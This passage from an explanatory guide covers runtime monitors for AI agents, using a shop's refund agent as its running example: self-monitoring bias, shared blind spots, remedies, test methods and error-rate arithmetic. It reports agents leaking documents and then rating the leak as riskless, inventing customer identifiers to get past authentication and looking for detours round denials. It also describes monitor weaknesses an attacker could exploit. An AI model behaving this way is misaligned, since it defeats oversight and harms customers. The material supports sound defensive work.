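The ratings rose mainly for wrong fixes, which are the ones a monitor needs to catch. In another test, the model had written insecure code after following a planted instruction, and it was up to five times as likely to approve that code when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

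Neither telling the model that it had written the code nor letting it reason more made much difference. The bias nearly disappeared in the coding tests when the fix came from another model. A developer who tests a self-monitor on a fixed set of examples may therefore measure a score of 0.99 for a monitor that scores 0.89 in deployment.

The study covered ten models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so it doesn't show whether models from 2026 behave the same way. The tasks were also short and simple compared with real agent runs.

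Moving the check to a new conversation largely removes this leniency, but it requires processing the transcript again and doesn't remove the model's blind spots. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that different reviewers found in the same work. Two sessions with the same model shared 52 to 62 percent of their findings. The overlap was 60 percent when the sessions used the same model but differed in what it could read, and 37 to 46 percent when they used different models.

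### Remedies and their costs

The shop can reduce each kind of sharing, but every remedy has a price:

| Remedy | What the monitor no longer shares | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another family | Part of the training | A second supplier, which also receives customer data, and perhaps a less capable monitor |
| Different information | The agent's context | A separate feed to maintain, and more wrong verdicts if it leaves out something important |
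| Deterministic checks | The model | Someone has to write and maintain the rules, and they can't judge meaning |
| Independent measurement | The source of observations | Access to a second source, and delay |
| Human review | The model, and the context if the reviewer reads the original messages | Staff time, and attention that declines as requests pile up |

The evidence for using a monitor from a different model family than the agent's is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But in Hossain and colleagues' tests, judges from different frontier developers had a correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Switching developers may therefore help less among the strongest models.

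Giving the monitor different information from the agent works best when it is chosen to counter a specific threat. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, withholds the agent's prose so that the agent's arguments can't sway the classifier. In the case of the parcel that turned up, the shop would instead add the customer's original messages to the summary the monitor sees. This uses more tokens but gives the monitor the fact that the agent lacked.

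Deterministic checks are the surest way to keep a monitor from sharing the agent's model, but a model shouldn't decide which rules those checks can cover. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examined 73 conditions from a credit agent already in use. Every model tested tended to claim that a program could check conditions that require judgement, though the exact rates are uncertain because there were only 24 such conditions. A shop that relied on such a claim might replace the condition "the customer asked for a refund" with a search for the word "refund".

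To measure independently, the monitor has to check the world instead of the agent's record of it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes that a recorded run may not contain evidence of the final state. Its system therefore runs tests and inspects files itself, and ordinary code computes the verdict, so no language model can approve the work on its own. To check whether a parcel is lost, the shop could ask the courier for a signature or a delivery photo, but the answer may take hours and still comes from the courier. The customer's bank can confirm a refund, but only after the shop has paid it.

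People have different weaknesses from models, but their mistakes aren't independent either. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, different programmers made mistakes that caused their programs to fail on the same inputs. A manager who reads only the agent's summary is also limited to the agent's context. If the summary leaves out the message that the parcel turned up, the manager will probably approve the refund too.

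None of these remedies fixes a shared specification on its own. If someone writes "customer" in the policy but means "person", a model from another family, a formula and a manager may all count accounts instead of people. Comparing two independent translations of the policy can expose some of these gaps. In Maji's test, even the same model produced matching results from the same text only 59.3 percent of the time. But a match may mean that both versions contain the same misunderstanding. The shared machine is the easiest problem to fix, because the monitor can run on a separate computer with its own clock.

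### A weaker monitor that errs differently

The monitor that differs most from the agent may also be a poor one. The shop could replace its monitor, which misses 35 percent of errors overall, with a weaker model that misses 40 percent of every kind of error. The weaker model doesn't share the agent's misreading, but harm would occur in 0.40 percent of runs instead of 0.35. The original monitor is better, even though more than half of the errors it misses are due to a blind spot it shares with the agent.

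The comparison changes if the shop uses both and lets either one block an action. If their misses are independent within each kind of error, both miss

$$0.5 \times (0.10 \times 0.40) + 0.5 \times (0.60 \times 0.40) = 0.14$$

of the errors, so harm occurs in 0.14 percent of runs. But false alarms add up as well. If the stronger monitor stops 1 percent of harmless actions and the weaker one stops 5 percent, together they stop up to 6 percent. Out of 1,000 legitimate refunds and e-mails, as many as 60 would need a person's attention instead of 10.

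Hossain and colleagues' results show that adding weaker judges to a panel can help or hurt. They compared the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 with an 11-judge panel that added three Gemini models and five small open models. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

| Majority vote correct | Three frontier judges | Mixed panel of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (400 pairs) | 93.3% | 91.5% |
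| PKU-SafeRLHF (300 pairs) | 68.0% | 71.3% |

The mixed panel contained more independent evidence in both tests, but it did better only on the one where the frontier judges performed poorly. In a vote, weak judges can overrule strong ones and let a harmful action through. But at a gate where any monitor can block an action, a weak monitor can only add refusals, so it can cause false alarms but not extra misses.

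OpenAI says it uses several monitors, including older models. An older model is usually weaker, but it may make different mistakes from the newest one. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier judges and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. But most of those small models came from other developers, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make more similar mistakes. An older model from the agent's own developer may therefore add less than the low correlation suggests.

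## Testing the monitor and reading its error rates

A shop can't take its monitor's error rates from a paper, because they depend on the agent, the tasks and the attacks. It has to measure them itself, and it makes sense to run the tests that can't hurt customers first:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay recorded traces | Whether the rules return the right verdicts on known histories | How the agent responds to a denial |
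| 2. Run the agent with the monitor in a test copy of the shop | Harm prevented, tasks completed, behaviour after a denial | How often real customers bring such cases |
| 3. Make the monitor fail | Whether the gate holds during a crash, a delay or a lost event | How often such failures will happen |
| 4. Report only, on live work | False alarms and staff workload in real cases | Behaviour after a denial, or harm that nobody notices |
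| 5. Enforce | The effect on customers and staff | The rate of very rare harm, except after a great many runs |

### Replay

The false alarms in the replay study by Kekatos and colleagues don't measure how much a gate would disrupt the agent's work, because after a real denial the agent might have asked for approval and finished a minute later, or it might have given up.

Hand-written traces also miss faults that their author didn't think of. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor for an agent that plans medical evacuations. The monitor passed all 18 hand-written traces, but when a program generated hundreds of variations, the monitor refused all 33 harmless runs in which the agent had obtained authority before opening a data feed. It was looking up the authority under the wrong name.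 In the hand-written attack, nobody had granted any authority, so the faulty lookup happened to give the right answer.

### Running the agent with the monitor in the loop

Before this test, someone should check that each task still has a solution the policy allows. *Permission Denied* (2026) found that strict permissions lowered coding agents' success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points on the full set of tasks, but by 2.4 to 13.5 points on a smaller set chosen with this check.

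Harm and completion need separate scores. In *AgentS4D* (2026), 97 percent of 4,461 unsafe runs still passed their completion test. These evaluations ran agents under enforcement (each pair of figures is without and then with the monitor):

| Monitor and test | Harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, customer service (τ²-bench), five Qwen models | At least 33 forbidden calls → 0 | 72.7 → 70.9% |
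| LeanGuard with read-only access, direct attacks | 57.9 → 5.9% of attacks succeed | 53.1 → 12.5% of harmless tasks |
| Evacuation monitor, 400 simulated missions | 77.0 → 0% of missions break a rule | 100 → 85.0% |
| Four checks on airline bookings, GPT-4o-mini | Not counted separately | 29.6 → 42.0% |
| Tool-Guard, retail support under attack, six models | 39.3 → 30.9% of runs fail | Included in the failure rate |

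*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each call against rules with "once" and "since" operators and denies it if any required fact is missing. As with Agent-C's 100 percent scores, the zero in the first row follows from the design. A language model that judged the runs against the full written policy still flagged 6.5 percent of them, compared with 9.7 percent without the monitor. Some of those flags were the judge's mistakes, but others concerned requirements that the formal rules leave out. Evaluators should therefore score harm using something other than the monitor's own rules.

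In the read-only test, the agent had no permission to change anything, so most harmless tasks that needed a change failed. In the telecom tasks, which rarely need changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75 percent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. Harmless tasks failed more because of the missing permissions than because of the checking.

The evacuation missions show that a drop in completion can be correct. The simulated agent abandoned 60 missions, and in all of them it couldn't reach any permitted hospital. It recovered in the other 80.5 percent of missions with a refusal. But it was an ordinary program written to interpret the reason for each refusal, and a language model may do worse.

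Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that blocking forbidden calls can raise task completion, as it did with Agent-C. Without blocking, an airline booking tool will carry out a forbidden cancellation without an error message, and the benchmark then counts the task as failed. Only one of their four checks, that the agent must read a record before changing it, depends on the agent's history. The other three compare the call with the current database. The gain held up when the team repeated the experiment with new random seeds, but they wrote and tested the checks on the same tasks and have not yet tested them on unseen ones.

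Their audit of the individual checks is just as useful, because it found a problem that the overall success rate didn't show. All 161 blocks by the cancellation check were correct, but only 2 of the 42 blocks by the baggage check were.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest contrast between offline and live results. It tests a retail support agent with a simulated customer who keeps pressing it to break policy. Offline, a set of fixed checks called Tool-Guard blocked 21 of 23 forbidden calls and none of 27 permitted ones. In live runs with the agent, Tool-Guard lowered the failure rate by only 8.4 percentage points. Tool-Guard doesn't read the conversation, so it can't enforce rules that depend on what the customer said. A run also counts as a failure if the agent resists the attack but doesn't complete the permitted part of the request.

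### What agents do after a denial

The wording of a denial affects how often the agent tries again. When LeanGuard returned only a notice that the call had not gone ahead, one small Qwen model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions. When the notice also named the broken rule and gave a hint, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 different actions. Across all five models, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1 percent of denied actions with the longer message and 5.5 percent with the shorter one. Recovery was rare with either message, but many of the denied actions had no permitted version.

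In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent kept running into the same denial and failed all five attempts. Other agents look for ways around a denial. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that invent customer identifiers to pass an authentication check and that find another unsafe route after a direct violation fails.

Ending the run prevents this but also prevents recovery. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models with the same rules under two kinds of enforcement. Blocking with a warning improved five models' scores for following the procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, went from 0.60 to 0.87. When the software instead ended the run after repeated violations, that model scored 0.53, partly because a stopped run never reaches its later steps. However, the warning mode isn't a real gate, because it lets an identical call through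 on the second try, which the models rarely made but an attacker would.

An agent may also hand the case to a person. In a harder version of TACT-Bench, a model-based monitor called Policy-Guard raised the number of handoffs made before the attack began from 1 to 19 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 2 to 29 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark excludes those runs, so part of the improvement under Policy-Guard comes from agents handing off cases early. The shop should count such handoffs as uncompleted tasks.

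### Making the monitor fail

Reddy and colleagues' checks and Policy-Guard both let a call through if the check itself crashes, so their results don't cover a broken monitor. The shop can test that case on purpose:

- Kill the monitor before a refund, during it and just after it. No refund should go out without a verdict, and none should go out twice.
- Delay the verdict past the gate's time limit. The gate should refuse the call, and a late approval shouldn't release it.
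- Delete the event that records a customer-record read, then request an outside e-mail. If events carry consecutive numbers, the monitor can detect the gap and deny the request.
- Deliver an event twice, or two events in the wrong order, and compare the refund total with the payment ledger.

The agent should be running during these tests, because it may change its plan when a service fails. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent may use another scanner or upload the file unscanned.

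Retries after a timeout are also hard to predict. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the software described a spare key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the software called it a "Candidate recovery key". The gate should therefore create the key for a refund itself.

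### Report-only mode, then enforcement

In report-only mode, the monitor records what it would have blocked while real work continues. The shop's existing controls have to stay in place because this mode doesn't protect anyone.

The log can overstate how many denials enforcement would produce. If the agent reads a record and then sends five e-mails to the courier without approval, the monitor logs five denials. Under enforcement, the first denial might have led to one approval that covered all five. The monitor's state also has to match what happened, so a refund that it would have blocked still counts towards the day's total once the shop has paid it.

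The shop can start by enforcing the exact rules, such as the refund limit, on a randomly chosen half of cases. It can then compare completed cases, complaints and reversed refunds between the two halves. Without random assignment, staff would tend to send the easy cases to one half.

### Three calculations

The following illustrative calculations use the 0.4 percent false alarm rate and 17 percent miss rate that Anthropic published for auto mode in March 2026. They are not predictions for Claude Code or for a shop.

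**False stops in a long run.** If each harmless action has a 0.4 percent chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the chance of at least one in 500 actions is

$$1 - 0.996^{500} \approx 0.865,$$

or about 86 percent. Real false alarms tend to cluster, because one unusual task can trigger the same rule repeatedly. The share of runs with a false alarm would then be lower, but the affected runs would have more of them. A false alarm may cost only one retry if the agent can continue, but it ruins the run if the monitor ends it.

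**How many alarms are real.** Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. Among 10,000 actions, the monitor catches 0.83 harmful ones on average and raises about 40 false alarms. The share of real alarms is

$$\frac{0.83}{0.83 + 40} \approx 0.02.$$

Catching every harmful action would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 2.4 percent, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 4 percent. This share also depends heavily on how common harm is. In a test where 1 action in 100 is harmful, about 68 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be real, so a figure from such a test doesn't apply to ordinary work.

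**What 52 cases can show.** Anthropic's 17 percent corresponds to nine misses in 52 dangerous actions. The Wilson formula, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus", gives the 95 percent interval

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $\hat p = 9/52$, $n = 52$ and $z = 1.96$. The result is about 9 to 30 percent. A perfect score can be just as uncertain. The evacuation monitor missed none of nine hand-written attacks, and the interval for zero misses in nine still reaches 29.9 percent. These intervals cover only chance, not any bias in the sample.

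### Action, run or incident

An incident here means all attempts at the same harmful outcome, even if several agents take part. The choice of unit can reverse the verdict on a monitor:

| What happens | Misses per harmful action | Misses per incident |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries ten versions of an e-mail that leaks a record, and the monitor blocks nine | 1 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| A leak takes three harmful steps, and the monitor blocks only the last | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

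Counting by action makes the first monitor look far better, but only the second prevents the leak. In the first calculation, the same monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent per action and 86 percent per run. The shop should count harm by incident, interruptions by run, and computation by action.

A monitor's measured performance also depends on what counts as a violation and which attacks are excluded. *NOMOS* (2026) tested rules that require a retail agent to get the customer's confirmation. The monitor clearly increased safely completed tasks when every action needed its own confirmation, but not when one confirmation could cover a batch. Sistla and colleagues report that *Tether* blocks 100 percent of "in-scope" attacks with fewer than 5 percent false positives on harmless work, but a reader needs to know which attacks were out of scope to interpret that result.

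### Early warnings and delay

A warning's lead is the time, or the number of actions, between the first alarm and the first harmful effect. A gate needs no lead, but a monitor that only alerts a person needs a lead longer than that person's response time. If the agent acts every 20 seconds and a manager needs five minutes to respond, the warning has to come at least 15 actions before the harm. In the AgentDojo replays that had any lead, the median was one call. Reports should also count the incidents that had no warning, because an average over the successful warnings leaves them out.

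The slowest checks matter more than the average when measuring delay. The evacuation monitor took 5.2 microseconds per event on average and 13.3 at the 99th percentile, but it ran inside the same program as the simulation, without using a network. A language-model monitor might need two seconds per check, which would add almost seven minutes to a run of 200 actions.

Measurements should also include how often the monitor intervenes. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a gate that used a small language model cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it gated 78 percent of all calls. On office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without the gate, task success fell from 26 to 16 percent.

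### Testing on the agent's own mistakes

Synthetic attacks are easy to produce in large numbers, but they may not include the mistakes that the monitor shares with the agent. Anthropic's classifier had a miss rate about three times as high on the agent's real errors as on synthetic data leaks. The two test sets contained different kinds of action, so the gap doesn't directly measure shared blind spots, but the lower rate alone would have been misleading.

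The shop can collect real errors by running its agent in the test copy, without the gate, on cases modelled on past complaints and disputed refunds. People who don't know the monitor's verdicts then mark the harmful requests and sort them by cause, such as a misread message, an incomplete summary, wrong tracking data or a planted instruction. The monitor judges the same requests afterwards.

The reviewers also have to check actions that the monitor would allow, or they will miss the harmful ones it doesn't catch. A random sample isn't enough when harm is rare. If a sample of 1,000 allowed actions contains no harmful ones, the true rate could still be almost 4 in 1,000. Customer complaints and mismatches in the payment ledger are better places to look.

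The report should then give a miss rate for each cause, because an average can hide a 60 percent miss rate on shared misreadings. For small groups, it should print the counts beside the percentages, since one miss in ten cases gives a confidence interval of about 2 to 40 percent. A new agent model can make different mistakes, so the shop should repeat the test after every change of model.

### A reviewer's checklist

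1. **Coverage.** Ask for the list of every route to an effect and the gate on each. Someone should have tested the denials at the destination, such as the payment ledger, including from sub-agents and resumed sessions.
2. **Trace integrity.** Check that the agent can't edit the log and that missing events cause a denial. The log should record every verdict, including "allow". In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), one system's decision logs were absent, so an empty list of interventions couldn't prove that there had been none.
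3. **Policy tests.** Look for traces that break each part of each rule, generated variations, and a count of correct and incorrect blocks per rule.
4. **Stop tests.** Start two actions at once, then pause, reject and cancel them. Nothing should take effect during the pause, after the rejection or after the cancellation.
5. **Reset tests.** Restart the agent after it has read a record and received an approval. The monitor should still count the record as read, require a new approval and keep the day's refund total.
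6. **Error rates.** Ask for counts, intervals and the unit, with misses listed by cause and completed tasks alongside. The figures should name the versions of the agent and the monitor.
7. **Who answers alarms.** Each shift needs a named person with the authority to stop a run and a deadline for responding. At the rates in the second calculation, 10,000 actions a day produce about 41 alarms. If each takes five minutes to check, that is almost three and a half hours of work a day, and the person will find a real problem less than once a day. Planted test alarms can show whether anyone still reads them carefully.
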